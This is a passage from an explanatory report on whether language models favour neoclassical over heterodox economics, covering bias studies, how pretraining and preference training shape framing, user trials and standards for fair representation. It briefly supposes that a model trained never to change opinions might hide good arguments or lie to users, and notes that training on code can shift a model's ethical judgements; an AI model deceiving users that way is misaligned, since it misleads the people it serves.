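| Higher inflation | −7.1 | −5.8 |
| Faster growth | +2.9 | +2.1 |

The weights changed sensibly with the policy. When GPT-4o mini played a central banker, for example, the weight of inflation rose to 12.9.

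Chupilkin concluded that the models are left of centre, but the ranking depends on the size of the change in each forecast. The two growth forecasts were 2 points and 0.5 points above the baseline, so both described an improvement, and they differed by only 1.5 points. The two inequality forecasts were 4 points apart on the Gini index, which would be a very large difference for most countries over two years. Per percentage point, growth and inflation have similar weights (2.94/1.5 = 1.96 and 7.09/3 = 2.36).

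The result for growth did not hold in the revised version of December 2025, in which Chupilkin reports that most models strongly prefer high growth as well as low unemployment and low inequality. Low inflation and low public debt matter less in both versions, so that result is more reliable. Every scenario also concerned a proposed new policy, and models might score the same policy differently if it were already in force.

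None of this shows which school of economic thought the model favours, because GPT-4o mini had to reply with a single number and no explanation. A post-Keynesian would probably prioritise employment over low inflation, but so would many mainstream economists.

### Models as judges of their own articles

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models 1,048 headlines from economic news. For each headline, a model wrote one article as a socialist journalist and one as a capitalist journalist. The researchers then showed the same model both articles in random order, without saying how the articles were produced, and asked which it preferred.

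| Model | Developer | Share of choices for the socialist article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 67% |
| GLM | THUDM | 59% |
| Gemma | Google | 54% |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | 49% |
| Phi | Microsoft | 49% |
| Llama | Meta | 47% |
| Command R | Cohere | 45% |

With this many headlines, 49% is indistinguishable from an even split. Qwen and GLM, the two models with a clear socialist preference, are both from China. Kennedy and colleagues suggest the preference may reflect regional ideology, but two models are too few to separate the effect of country from the effects of other differences between developers.

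A model may prefer an article without agreeing with it. It might write better socialist articles than capitalist ones, and then pick the better article. Having each model judge articles that another model wrote would help to separate quality from ideology. When the researchers asked which article was less biased, Qwen and Mistral also often chose a different article from the one they preferred.

The socialist articles need not be Marxian either. One, headlined "How to Focus in a Manic Market", blamed speculation and the pursuit of profit for bubbles that hurt ordinary people. A post-Keynesian could have written that, or a mainstream economist who worries about financial regulation. To check the articles, ten people labelled 500 of them as socialist, neutral or capitalist, with the giveaway words masked, and 75% of their labels matched the intended slant. They had been asked to look at values,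 tone and themes, so even if every label had matched, that would not show that an article used Marxian concepts.

### Intervention for neoclassical reasons

A model can favour government intervention and still reason like a neoclassical economist. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, the interventionist side supports government action to correct market failures, reduce inequality and expand social insurance. Market failure is a neoclassical idea, and economists often use it to argue for social insurance.

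Suppose half the people in a town cost an insurer 1,000 a year each in medical bills and the other half cost 5,000, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. If everyone bought insurance, the insurer would break even at a price of 3,000. But the healthy half think insurance is worth only 2,000, so they don't buy it. The insurer now has only the costly customers and must charge 5,000, which they are willing to pay. The healthy go uninsured even though insurance is worth twice what it would cost to cover them. If the government pays 1,200 towards each policy, the insurer can break even with buyers paying 1,800 instead of 3,000, and everyone joins.

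Economists call this problem adverse selection. The explanation uses self-interested buyers, prices and equilibrium, all standard neoclassical tools, and predicts that a subsidy will greatly increase coverage. Models lean furthest towards intervention on health. That would make sense if they had learned mainstream health economics, where such arguments are common, but it does not prove that they reason this way.

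Concern about inequality fits neoclassical methods as well. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) had models divide money between themselves and others, and most preferred equal splits. They measured this preference with a standard formula in which people maximise their own payoff minus a penalty for inequality. For someone who is ahead, the simplest version is:

satisfaction = own money − b × (own money − the other person's money)

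If someone has 10 to divide, keeping everything gives them a satisfaction of 10 − 10b, while splitting it equally gives them 5. Anyone whose b is above 0.5 therefore maximises their satisfaction by sharing equally. Cook and colleagues estimate that models dislike inequality more than people in similar experiments usually do, but rewording the prompt can change this, for example by hiding the social context.

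These tests also group different schools together on the market side. A Chicago economist and an Austrian might both predict that a subsidy will backfire, and a test that records only the predicted sign would give them the same score. The prompt for the 20-model comparison also asked for a short explanation with each prediction, so economists could sort the interventionist predictions by whether they are based on market failure, total spending or class.

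### Why this need not conflict with the Freshwater result

Gürdal and Torul found that models' votes match those of market-oriented "Freshwater" economists slightly more often than those of other economists on the same panel. This does not necessarily contradict the interventionist lean, because Gürdal and Torul compared models' opinions with economists' opinions, while the study that found the lean compared models' predictions with published results. A model could correctly predict that a tax credit will raise employment and still vote against the credit because it costs too much.

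A model's average lean also depends on the mix of topics. If it leans towards intervention on health but not on trade, a larger share of health questions will move its average towards intervention. The economists' panel votes on many questions about trade and monetary policy, while the 878 findings include more than twice as many about health as about trade.

The two studies may even agree on how individual models compare. Three models appear in both, if the Grok 4.1 in the first study is comparable with the Grok 4.1 Fast in the second. In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the closest to Freshwater economists relative to their "Saltwater" rivals, followed by Grok 4.1 and then GPT-5.2. The accuracy gaps in the second study put them in the same order from market to intervention, at −0.9 for Claude, +1.6 for Grok and +10.2 for GPT-5.2. With only three models, the orders would match by chance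 one time in six.

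## Why might a model favour one school, and does it affect users?

A preference for neoclassical explanations could come from any stage of a model's training or from the wording of a prompt, but nobody has yet traced one to its source. Researchers have shown that further training can shift a model's political leanings. So far, only experiments with people support the idea that human raters pass on their own preference for mainstream economics.

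| Possible cause | Evidence from models | Evidence from people or publications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text used in pretraining | Extra training on Marxist text changed how a small model relates political words | Few economics journals are heterodox |
| Raters' preferences | None about schools | Economists and students agree more with statements under mainstream names |
| Preference training | It moved a small model left or right | None needed, since the effect shows in models |
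| "Expert economist" prompts | None that isolates the phrase | Most prominent economists are mainstream |

The preference itself is also unmeasured. Some teachers report it. In CORE Econ's 2026 interview *Introducing Peter Nunez & His AI Tutor for The Economy*, Nunez, an economics graduate who is building a tutor for a free introductory textbook, says that models fall back on the standard textbooks. He credits CORE's director, Wendy Carlin, with observing that they always default to market theory. Neither gives a count of answers, and both teach from a different book, so they would notice a standard answer more readily.

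### Journals and the open web

Heterodox journals are a small part of the academic literature. Baccini, Barabesi and Debernardi (2025), in *Exploring the Shape of Economics*, grouped journals by shared editors, authors and references, and by how similar their abstracts are. They could place 875 of 1,092 journals in a group, and 33 of those 875 (just under 4%) are in a "post-Keynesian and heterodox" group.

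That figure is probably too low. Baccini and colleagues note that the group includes only a small subset of a longer list of heterodox journals, because their database omits some titles and others were placed in different groups. Many of these others are in the groups for the history of economic thought (14 journals) and the economics of innovation (22). Counting every journal in those two groups as heterodox would raise the share to about 8%, which is too high because some of them are not heterodox.

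The other 92% are not all neoclassical, since they include journals of accounting, statistics, tourism and transport, whose articles rarely involve a theory of wages. The group that contains the five most prestigious economics journals has 33 members, the same number as the heterodox group. The number of journals is therefore a poor guide to how often each explanation of wages appears in a model's training data, which also depends on how much each journal publishes and how often other texts repeat the explanation.

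Citations may matter more than the number of titles. The heterodox journals cite much of the same literature as the core journals. Baccini and colleagues think this is very likely because heterodox economists discuss the core's work while the core ignores theirs. Suppose 96 mainstream articles on wages explain only the neoclassical theory of marginal productivity, and four heterodox articles explain it before offering an alternative. A model's training data would then contain the neoclassical explanation 100 times and a heterodox one four times.

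Models also learn from the open web, where the balance is different. Paul Kronlund-Drouault trained several small models on Marxist writing for *Propaganda is All You Need* (2024), and chose it because so much good Marxist writing is free. The paper doesn't compare this with other schools, but Austrian writing is also freely available through outlets such as Mises Daily and FEE. Post-Keynesians and institutionalists probably depend more on journals and academic books. If the volume of text determines how well a model can present a school, models should present the Marxian and Austrian cases better than the post-Keynesian and institutionalist ones.

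The amount of training text about a school may still not affect how a model frames economic questions by default. Much of what people write about Marx concerns politics or history, and some of it comes from opponents who get his theory wrong. Millions of words about Marxism could therefore include few Marxian explanations of everyday economic matters, such as a nurse's pay.

Kronlund-Drouault provides some direct evidence that training text changes a model's associations. In GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, the distances between certain words changed after further training on Trotskyist writing. A shorter distance should mean that the model treats two words as closer in meaning.

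| Pair of words | Distance before | Distance after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stalin and Marx | 1,984 | 2,249 |
| Communism and authoritarianism | 1,523 | 5,345 |
| Fascism and capitalism | 2,199 | 385 |

The changes match what a Trotskyist would say about these words. But Kronlund-Drouault calls the pairs cherry-picked, and none of them concerns value, wages or profit. The experiment also added Marxist text to an already trained model, so it doesn't test the effect of such text when it is a small part of a commercial model's training data.

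### Whose name is on the argument

In post-training, a model also learns from people who rate its answers. No published study appears to show how these raters respond to different schools of economics, but two experiments show how economists and students respond to different names.

In the Progressive Economy Forum's *Neoclassical economics and ideological bias*, the economists Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang summarise their survey experiment with more than 2,400 economists in 19 countries. Participants read the same 15 quotations, but Javdani and Chang randomly changed the author's name. About 82% of participants agreed that people should reject an argument only on its substance, but participants were significantly more likely to reject a quotation when it carried the name of somebody outside the mainstream.

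The summary gives the size of the effect for one quotation, in which Keynes criticises "symbolic pseudo-mathematical methods" in economics. Agreement was 11.6% higher when the quotation was attributed to Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate known for highly mathematical theory. The effect for a typical quotation may be smaller, since authors tend to pick striking examples.

The Arrow example also has an innocent explanation, which is that a warning about mathematics is more persuasive from somebody who has used it with great success. And an economist who knows little about a topic may reasonably give weight to an expert's name. Neither explanation fits well with the principle that most participants endorsed, although that principle is about rejecting an argument and the experiment measured degrees of agreement.

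Other patterns are harder to explain by reasonable trust alone. The effect was stronger among mainstream economists than among heterodox ones, and stronger the further right participants were politically. It was also stronger among economists with doctorates from the United States, Canada, Asia and Scandinavia than among those trained in South America, Africa or the Mediterranean countries. If people who rate model answers behave similarly, it would matter where a developer recruits them.

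A second experiment found the same effect in students. Javdani and Chang (2025), in *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds*, tested 2,735 economics students from 10 countries, 67% of whom said they judge arguments only by their substance. Students agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream source instead of a mainstream one. They also agreed less when the mainstream name was removed, so part of the effect comes from respect for famous mainstream economists rather than hostility to heterodox ones.

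Among doctoral students, the bias against non-mainstream sources was more than twice as large as among undergraduates and master's students. Javdani and Chang suggest that years of mainstream teaching may strengthen the bias, or that students who already accept the mainstream may be more likely to start a doctorate. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because it compares different students at one point in time. Following the same students from their first year into a doctorate would show whether their bias grew during their studies or was already stronger at the start.

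Under either explanation, a developer choosing raters would face the same trade-off. Raters with doctorates in economics are more likely to spot a mistake in an answer about wages, but they may also be more likely to mark down a sound heterodox answer.

However, this argument has a gap, because a rater usually sees an answer with no author. The bias could therefore operate only through names inside the answer ("as Marx argued") or vocabulary that reveals the school. Javdani and Chang kept the wording of each statement constant, so they did not test whether "surplus value" provokes the same reaction as Marx's name. A developer could test this by showing economists pairs of unsigned answers that differ in framing but match in accuracy and clarity, and recording which they prefer.

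### How training can magnify a small preference

In preference training, developers give a program pairs of answers and mark the better one in each pair. The program then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely, while a second term in the calculation keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical account of this method, if two kinds of answer differ only in framing, training changes the odds between them as follows:

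new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the neoclassical answer, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a pretrained model gives a neoclassical answer nine times out of ten, so the old odds are 9 to 1, and raters prefer that answer 60% of the time, so p is 0.6. With β at 1, the new odds are 13.5 to 1, and 93% of answers are neoclassical. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the new odds are about 519 to 1, and 99.8% of answers are neoclassical.

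A mild preference among raters could therefore almost eliminate every other framing. If raters instead preferred the heterodox answer 60% of the time, the same setting would leave only 13.5% of answers neoclassical. Real training stops before it reaches these limits, and real answers differ in length, accuracy and tone as well as framing. Raters might also reward an answer that mentions several schools. Nobody has published the value of p for schools of economics.

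Researchers can deliberately shift a model's politics through preference training. *PoliTune* (2024) used left-leaning and right-leaning sets of preferred answers to train Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The trained versions moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale, and GPT-4's grades of their answers showed the same shift. The method was less efficient without a set of examples that teach a model to follow instructions.

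This 2024 result shows that a developer can deliberately give a small model a political lean, but not that any developer has done so by accident, or that a shift to the left also brings in Marxian or post-Keynesian concepts.

A later study by Kronlund-Drouault, which also used preference training on Marxist data, looked at how deep such changes go. The preference training changed fewer of the model's word associations than training on plain text did, and in more predictable ways. He suggests that preference training works near the surface, like an instruction to play a role, but this is only a hypothesis from a small exploratory study.

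If the hypothesis is right, the two causes would have different effects. A model that defaults to neoclassical answers because of its raters should still write a good Marxian case on request, because the knowledge is still in the model. A model trained on too little post-Keynesian economics should handle it badly even when a user asks for it by name.

Training can also change a model's opinions unintentionally. A later revision of Kronlund-Drouault's paper discusses a 2025 finding that training on code of different quality can shift a model's ethical judgements. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* examines a related problem with ideology. A developer could therefore change a model's economic views without post-training it on any economics, though no study has shown this for schools of economic thought.

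A developer's country might matter too. Kennedy and colleagues suggested this for the two Chinese models that preferred socialist articles. But when they also offered a neutral article, choices on economic topics spread more evenly over the three options, so forcing a choice between two articles probably exaggerated the preference. Even a real national difference could come from the training text, the raters or the developer's instructions. Models from different companies agree nearly as often as models from the same company, which suggests that industry-wide influences matter more than any one company's choices.

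### "You are an expert economist"

A prompt can steer a model towards one school without naming it. When a user tells a model to answer as an expert economist, the model produces the kind of text such a person would probably write, and most expert economists are mainstream.

Suppose a model has learned from 1,000 texts about wages, 700 of them neoclassical and 300 from other schools. If 40% of the neoclassical texts introduce their author as an expert economist, but only 10% of the others do, then 280 neoclassical texts and 30 others match a prompt that tells the model to answer as an expert economist. Other schools account for 30% of all the texts but under 10% of the matching ones, although the prompt mentions no theory. The role that Gürdal and Torul gave every model could have had the same effect.

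Prompts can also steer a model away from market theory. Nunez built the CORE Econ tutor from Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, Copilot, by adding instructions of up to about 8,000 characters and links to CORE's material. He calls the approach surprisingly effective, but he said so before testing with students began, and much of the prompt concerns teaching style, such as keeping answers short. If the tutor does stop defaulting to market theory, the CORE material may explain more of the change than the instructions do.

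### What a short conversation changes

The best recent evidence on users comes from a randomised trial about inflation. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) recruited about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and assigned them to four groups. One group learned the recent inflation rate. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third did both, and a control group did neither. The trial's registration, *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making*, lists a planned sample of 750 to 1,250 people per group.

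The design makes it possible to measure pass-through, which is how much people's spending changes when their beliefs about inflation change:

pass-through = change in spending / change in expected inflation

The information about past inflation shifts people's expectations, and the conversation shifts what they do about them. Suppose that, among people who don't talk to the AI, the information lowers expected inflation by 2 percentage points and planned spending by $20 a month. Pass-through is then $10 per point. If the same fall in expectations raises spending by $10 among people who do talk to the AI, pass-through is −$5 per point. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

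Gorodnichenko and Heil found that talking to the AI changed the pass-through, for actual as well as planned spending. Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. But the conversation did little to change their understanding of economic concepts, their uncertainty or their narratives about inflation (roughly, the stories they tell about why prices rise). Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that people may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it.

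The advice to cut back does not show which school a model favours. If savings earn 3% and prices are about to rise by 6%, a household has a reason to buy now under standard theory, because $1,000 in the bank will grow to $1,030 while the goods it could have bought will cost $1,060. But under the same theory, the household should spend less if its wages will not keep up with prices. A post-Keynesian could also advise one family to cut back, and still worry about the paradox of thrift if an assistant gives millions of families that advice.

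The most relevant result for framing is that participants' narratives about inflation did not change. This suggests that five minutes with an AI does not replace a person's explanation of inflation with the model's. But participants who asked how to pay their bills gave the AI little reason to explain inflation. A student who spends a term asking a model why prices rise or why nurses earn less than bankers receives many more explanations, and we cannot predict from this trial what that student will come to believe.

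The trial also did not vary the framing. To learn whether framing affects users, researchers would have to assign some people to an assistant that explains inflation by, say, excess demand and others to one that explains it by firms' mark-ups, with both giving the same practical advice. They could then compare the groups' spending and explanations of inflation to see whether framing affects what people buy or only what they understand.

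The trial does show that advice can change behaviour without changing understanding. A model's framing could therefore influence people who never learn the concepts behind it, if the framing affects which actions the model recommends. For example, an assistant might suggest a training course if it attributes low pay to a lack of skills, or joining a union if it attributes low pay to weak bargaining power.

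In another experiment, reported in Noahpinion's *Roundup #84*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences, and found that AI advice made choices less polarised on average. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that models only tell users what they want to hear.

But AI advice can reduce polarisation and still favour one side. Suppose two users rate a policy at 2 and 8 out of 10. If the advice moves them to 4 and 6, their average stays at 5. If it moves them to 6 and 8, the gap shrinks by the same amount, but the average rises to 7. Similarly, a Marxian student and an Austrian student could both come to explain wages by marginal product after a year with the same assistant.

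## What would count as fair representation of contested economics?

What counts as a fair answer depends on the kind of economic question. If logic can settle the question, a fair answer gives the correct result. If the question is about cause and effect, a fair answer follows the evidence. If it is about what a word like "exploitation" should mean, a fair answer gives each school's view in terms that economists in that school would accept.

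Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that true political neutrality in AI is neither feasible nor always desirable, though developers can approximate it. In economics, a developer could give each school equal space, space in proportion to its share of economists, or space in proportion to the evidence for it. The developer could also aim for equal approval from each school, or have the model use a single framing and name it openly.

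### Equal space for every school

Suppose a user asks why nurses earn less than bankers and the model writes 500 words. Under an equal-space rule, each of the five schools gets 100 words. This rule is attractive because nobody has to rank the schools first. A developer who decides how much room the Marxian account deserves has already taken a position on how good it is. Anyone can also check whether the model followed the rule by counting words.

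But equal space can mislead readers about how strong each case is. *AI's Political Architecture* describes an American precedent, the Fairness Doctrine of 1949, which required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. This kind of neutrality risks giving fringe views as much airtime as well-supported ones. Many people also believe that the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversial topics, and a similar rule could make a model vague.

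Giving each school equal space also produces filler. Institutionalists have no general theory of price, so if a user asks for one, 100 words on institutionalism would mostly explain why the school doesn't have one.

### Space in proportion to the profession

Most users cannot check an economic argument themselves, and the majority view among experts is often their best clue. Carment says that, from a mainstream point of view, teaching Marx to first-year economics students makes no more sense than teaching the four humours to first-year medical students.

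Proportional space would leave very little room for heterodox schools. By the journal counts discussed earlier, heterodox journals are between 4% and 8% of the total. If a model used those shares, the four heterodox schools would get 20 to 40 of the 500 words, or 5 to 10 each, which is enough to name the Marxian view but not to explain it.

Heterodox economists reply that these weights partly reflect exclusion. Carment quotes the economist Fred Lee, who called the ranking of departments and journals a circular argument in which top departments publish in quality journals and quality journals publish economists from top departments. Interviewed for *The future of heterodox economics* (Ghilarducci, Knauss and colleagues, 2023), the textbook author David Colander described a group at the top ten schools who think they are the complete profession. In Javdani and Chang's experiments, economists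 agreed less with a quotation when it carried a less mainstream name, which also supports the claim of exclusion.

Mainstream economists can reply that schools also lose ground because their predictions fail. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, some Austrian-school economists warned that central banks' money creation would soon cause high inflation, but US inflation averaged about 2% a year through the 2010s. A school can also lose ground by making few testable predictions. Ghilarducci and colleagues call heterodox theorising "uneven and sometimes weak" and say that neglect of empirical work has isolated it further. Their criticism is more persuasive than a rival's would be because they want alternatives to neoclassical economics to succeed.

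However, mainstream economics has also failed at prediction. Ghilarducci and colleagues quote Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2009 that few economists saw the crisis coming and that nothing in the prevailing models suggested such a collapse was possible. They add that the crisis led to almost no change in how universities teach economics. If professional standing closely followed predictive success, the mainstream should have lost some standing. They credit the Keynesian economist Hyman Minsky with a theory of financial fragility that seemed to describe the risks accurately two decades earlier. A theory of how crises build up is less impressive than a forecast of when one will happen, but the prevailing models offered less.

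Nobody has measured how much of the mainstream's weight comes from exclusion and how much from better work. But even a large correction for exclusion would not lead to equal space. If exclusion has halved the number of heterodox journals, undoing it would raise their share from 8 in every 100 journals to 16 in every 108, or about 15%. In 500 words, that share would be 75 words for four schools.

### Space in proportion to the evidence

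A model could weigh the evidence directly instead of counting experts, which would let it give a minority view the most space when that view is right. Carment teaches the post-Keynesian idea that the money supply is endogenous, meaning roughly that it grows as banks lend and is not fixed in advance by the central bank. Undergraduates still learn that the central bank controls the quantity of money, although Carment cites research that found major central banks had largely abandoned a related doctrine by the 1990s. A model that followed the textbooks would give more space to the version that central banks no longer use.

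Evidence can favour one view over another only when both try to answer the same question. "This minimum wage will cost many jobs" and "it will cost none" do. But a neoclassical economist may explain a nurse's wage by the revenue one more nurse brings in, while a Marxian explains it by what it costs to keep a nurse able to work. These explanations partly answer different questions, so a study that confirms the first does not automatically count against the second, and presenting both is not false balance. A model can also make the opposite mistake to false balance, which is to present a live dispute as settled.

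Schools of economic thought disagree about what counts as evidence. Mises thought that experience could not refute the core of economic theory, institutionalists value detailed histories of particular industries, and mainstream economists prefer statistical estimates of cause and effect. Anyone weighing the evidence has to choose between these methods, and that choice can favour one school.

The available evidence also depends on what economists have chosen to study. Ghilarducci and colleagues draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's idea that research programmes have a "protective belt", which lets researchers ignore awkward findings for a long time if the core theory keeps producing useful results. Thin evidence for a heterodox claim may therefore mean that researchers tested it and it failed, or that few people tested it, and a fair answer makes clear which is the case.

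### Equal approval from each school

Another approach is to let each side judge how well an answer presents its own view. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes "maximum equal approval", which means that as many people as possible on each side should say the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side.

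Stray rejects the simpler goal of an AI that never changes anyone's mind. A model trained to have no effect on opinions might hide good arguments or even lie to keep users from being persuaded.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn the idea into a formula. They discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and from these they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

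These invented approval rates show how it works for the question "Is profit exploitation?"

| Answer | Neoclassical economists | Marxian economists | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No", with neoclassical reasons | 90% | 20% | 70 |
| "Yes", with Marxian reasons | 15% | 85% | 70 |
| A refusal to answer | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Both cases, with the Marxian one put carelessly | 75% | 50% | 25 |
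| Both cases put well | 75% | 72% | 3 |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but it is eliminated because both groups prefer the last answer. The careless answer is also eliminated, because Marxians prefer the last answer and neoclassical economists like the two equally. Of the three answers that remain, the last has the smallest gap, so it is selected.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 divisive US issues, such as abortion and gun control. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts, generated eight answers to each, and had 7,434 people each rate four answers. One type of answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs. It achieved maximum equal approval most often, and the two sides' approval of it differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that argued only for their own side.

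This suggests that people often accept an answer that includes their opponents' case. But the participants were members of the public rating answers about policy. An economist who has worked within a school of thought for thirty years may be harder to satisfy with an account of its theory.

The standard's main weakness is that people can approve of something false. Stray and colleagues tested it on questions that depend on values, such as whether to support carbon taxes, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. So their results don't show how the standard would work in a factual dispute.

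With more than two schools, a fairness rule can also lower approval in most of them for a small gain in one. Suppose one answer gets 70% approval from each of four schools and 40% from Austrians, while a blander answer gets 45% from all five. A rule that minimises the gap in approval would select the blander answer, and so would a rule that maximises the lowest approval, even though four schools lose 25 points each and the Austrians gain only 5. Stray and colleagues allow for other rules, including approval in proportion to how many people take each side, but that would bring back the dispute over the profession's weights.

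### One framing, openly named

A model could also answer in a single framing if it names that framing, for example by opening with "In the standard neoclassical account". One connected explanation is easier to use than several partial ones, and readers can see from the label that other accounts exist.

Economists have a similar argument about teaching. Samuel Bowles and Wendy Carlin warn that setting schools side by side can turn economics into a "paradigm tournament" with few shared concepts. They prefer to combine the schools' insights in one framework, so that students can do economics rather than only talk about it. Their example is Paul Samuelson, who realised that classical theory was a poor guide when an economy has idle resources, and combined it with Keynesian theory in his textbook.

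Carment cautiously argues for integration in heterodox courses, built around problems such as housing and inflation. He says he doesn't care whether students remember that endogenous money is a post-Keynesian idea, as long as it helps them understand financial crises. A model that taught the idea this way would use a heterodox framing without naming it, which this standard forbids just as it forbids an unnamed neoclassical framing.

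In *The Case for Genuine Pluralism in Economics Education*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Australian Political Economy*, Thornton (2026) replies that a single framework is not pluralist, however many schools contributed to it. He compares it to "fusion cooking", which still offers only one dish. Carment had suggested that lessons on inflation could go straight to the work of the economist Isabella Weber. Thornton objects that Marc Lavoie, a leading post-Keynesian, has criticised the argument by Weber and others that profits drove recent inflation. Students who learned only Weber's explanation would not know that heterodox economists disagree about it.

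Neither article measures whether students reason better after one kind of course than the other. Thornton reports that a survey of nine schools of thought is the most popular subject, by five to one, at the School of Political Economy, which he directs. But people who enrol there probably already want to compare schools of thought.

Thornton's rule of thumb is more useful for AI. He argues that the fewer economics courses a student takes, the more pluralist those courses should be. Carment also sees special value in side-by-side teaching for first-year students. Someone who asks a model a single question about why wages differ is much like a student who takes a single course. But a shop owner who wants help setting prices doesn't need an explanation of five schools of thought.

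Labeling an answer "neoclassical" has limited value for a beginner, who cannot tell from the label what a Marxian economist would have said. If every answer has the same label, users still learn only one school. A model can reduce this problem by adding a sentence about a rival account, such as "A Marxian economist would start by asking where the bank's profits come from."

Hlaimi and Maloney, economists at the University of Exeter, warn in a 2026 paper that AI in economics teaching can obscure value assumptions and reward fluent procedure over critical reflection. They propose "structured pluralism", openness about values, and assessment based on how students justify their conclusions. A teacher could apply this to a model's answer by asking students which assumptions it depends on and which school would reject them, so that they would learn something even from a one-sided answer.

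### Who decides which schools count?

Most of these standards need a list of schools, and the choice of list can change the result. Thornton quotes the economist Rod O'Donnell, who recalls four main schools from the 1970s: neoclassical, post-Keynesian, institutionalist and Marxist. O'Donnell's more complete list for today adds ecological, behavioural, neo-Ricardian, Austrian and feminist economics. If every school got equal space in a 500-word answer, each would get 125 words under the first list and 56 under the second. The Austrian school was already a century old in the 1970s, so it can't be missing from the older list because it was too new.

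Splitting a school has the opposite effect. Carment reports Lavoie's view that post-Keynesians form five competing subgroups. If each subgroup counted as a school alongside the other four traditions, post-Keynesians would get five-ninths of the answer.

O'Donnell would include only work that is logical and rigorous, but economists dispute which work qualifies. Thornton uses the same test to accuse neoclassical economics of "astonishing failures" in both respects. A more practical rule is to include a school if it gives a distinct answer to the question and working economists would recognise that answer as theirs. A developer's own staff are a poor choice to apply this rule if most of them learned economics from the same textbooks. Economists from several schools could each nominate schools to include. Researchers could then publish the list and report how a model's score changes when they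 add or drop a school.

The order in which a model presents the schools also matters. Carment argues that heterodox courses marginalise feminist and ecological economics by teaching them late or making them optional. A model that always begins with the neoclassical account and adds the others under "criticisms" marginalises them in a similar way, even if it gives every school the same number of words.

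### Trying the standards on three questions

| Standard | Can capital be measured independently of the profit rate? | Does a minimum wage cut employment? | Is profit exploitation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal space | Treats a proof as one opinion among five | Hides how strong the studies are | Works for schools that have a view |
| Share of the profession | Suggests yes, because most macroeconomists use a single figure for capital | Works if economists have followed the evidence | Makes the majority's definition look like a finding |
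| Share of the evidence | **Gives the proof and its assumptions** | **Gives the likely effect and its conditions** | Cannot choose a definition |
| Equal approval | May water down the proof | May reward vagueness | **Gives each definition in terms its adherents accept** |
| One named framing | Cannot excuse an error | Can explain the result, but not replace it | Works if the rival definitions follow |

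Whether capital can be measured without using prices is a question of logic. The Cambridge dispute showed that it can be if a list of machines is enough, but not if different machines must be added into a single total. A model should state this as plainly as a result in arithmetic, even though most macroeconomists work with a single figure.

The same rule can go against heterodox economists. Okishio's theorem about the rate of profit holds under its assumptions, and a fair answer states this before explaining why some Marxians reject those assumptions. Whether either result matters much in a real economy is a separate question that requires evidence.

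The question about the minimum wage is empirical, so a fair answer starts with the best estimates and the conditions they were measured under, such as the size of the increase relative to local pay. Suppose good studies found that raising the minimum wage by 10% cut the number of low-paid jobs by 1%. If hours stayed the same and everyone affected earned the minimum, their total pay would rise by about 9% (1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089), whichever school of economics one favors.

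Following the evidence also means giving better studies more weight. For example, comparing similar neighbouring areas where only one raised its minimum wage is more informative than comparing one area before and during a recession.

The schools matter when the model explains the estimate. As in the workshop, either monopsony or workers' extra spending could explain why few jobs disappear. Ghilarducci and colleagues note that mainstream labour economists increasingly use monopsony theory, so a small effect would not by itself show that a heterodox school is right.

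The question about exploitation is conceptual. Two economists could agree about every wage, price and profit in a workshop and still disagree about whether its owner exploits anyone. A fair short answer might read:

> Whether employers exploit workers depends on what you mean by exploitation. Marxian economists say they do, even when they are honest and pay the going rate, because workers produce more value than they receive in wages and owners can keep the difference by virtue of owning the workplace. Neoclassical economists usually say that employers exploit workers only if they pay them less than the value they add, which can happen when few other firms are hiring. In a competitive market, they see profit as a return on capital. Austrian economists say profit isn't exploitation. Owners usually pay wages before they sell the product, so profit rewards them for waiting and for judging correctly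 what customers will want. Post-Keynesian and institutionalist economists tend to ask about power: how much competition a firm faces, how strong its workers' unions are and what the law lets owners claim. Evidence can help show whether an employer pays workers less than they add, but it can't settle which definition to use, which depends partly on whether you think owning a business and risking money in it entitles someone to a share of what it produces.

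The wording of the last sentence matters. Asking whether owners are entitled to "what other people produce" would concede the Marxian case, because neoclassical and Austrian economists think capital contributes to the product too. The question would favour the owners if it mentioned only risk and not ownership.

The answer gives some schools more space than others. Post-Keynesians and institutionalists share a sentence because neither school makes exploitation its central concept, though an institutionalist might fairly ask for more about property law. Only adherents can say whether they recognise their own view in the answer, so a developer would need to ask them.

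### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, combines several of these standards. On factual questions, models should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several perspectives, they should make the best case for each and give more attention to those with wider acceptance and better evidence. They should avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, and should generally argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks. The *Model Spec* also counts refusing to discuss a polarising topic as having an agenda.

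Acceptance and evidence can conflict, as they do over the measurement of capital, and the rule does not specify which should take priority or whose acceptance counts. Marxian economics might get more attention if the relevant group were the general public worldwide than if it were only economics professors.

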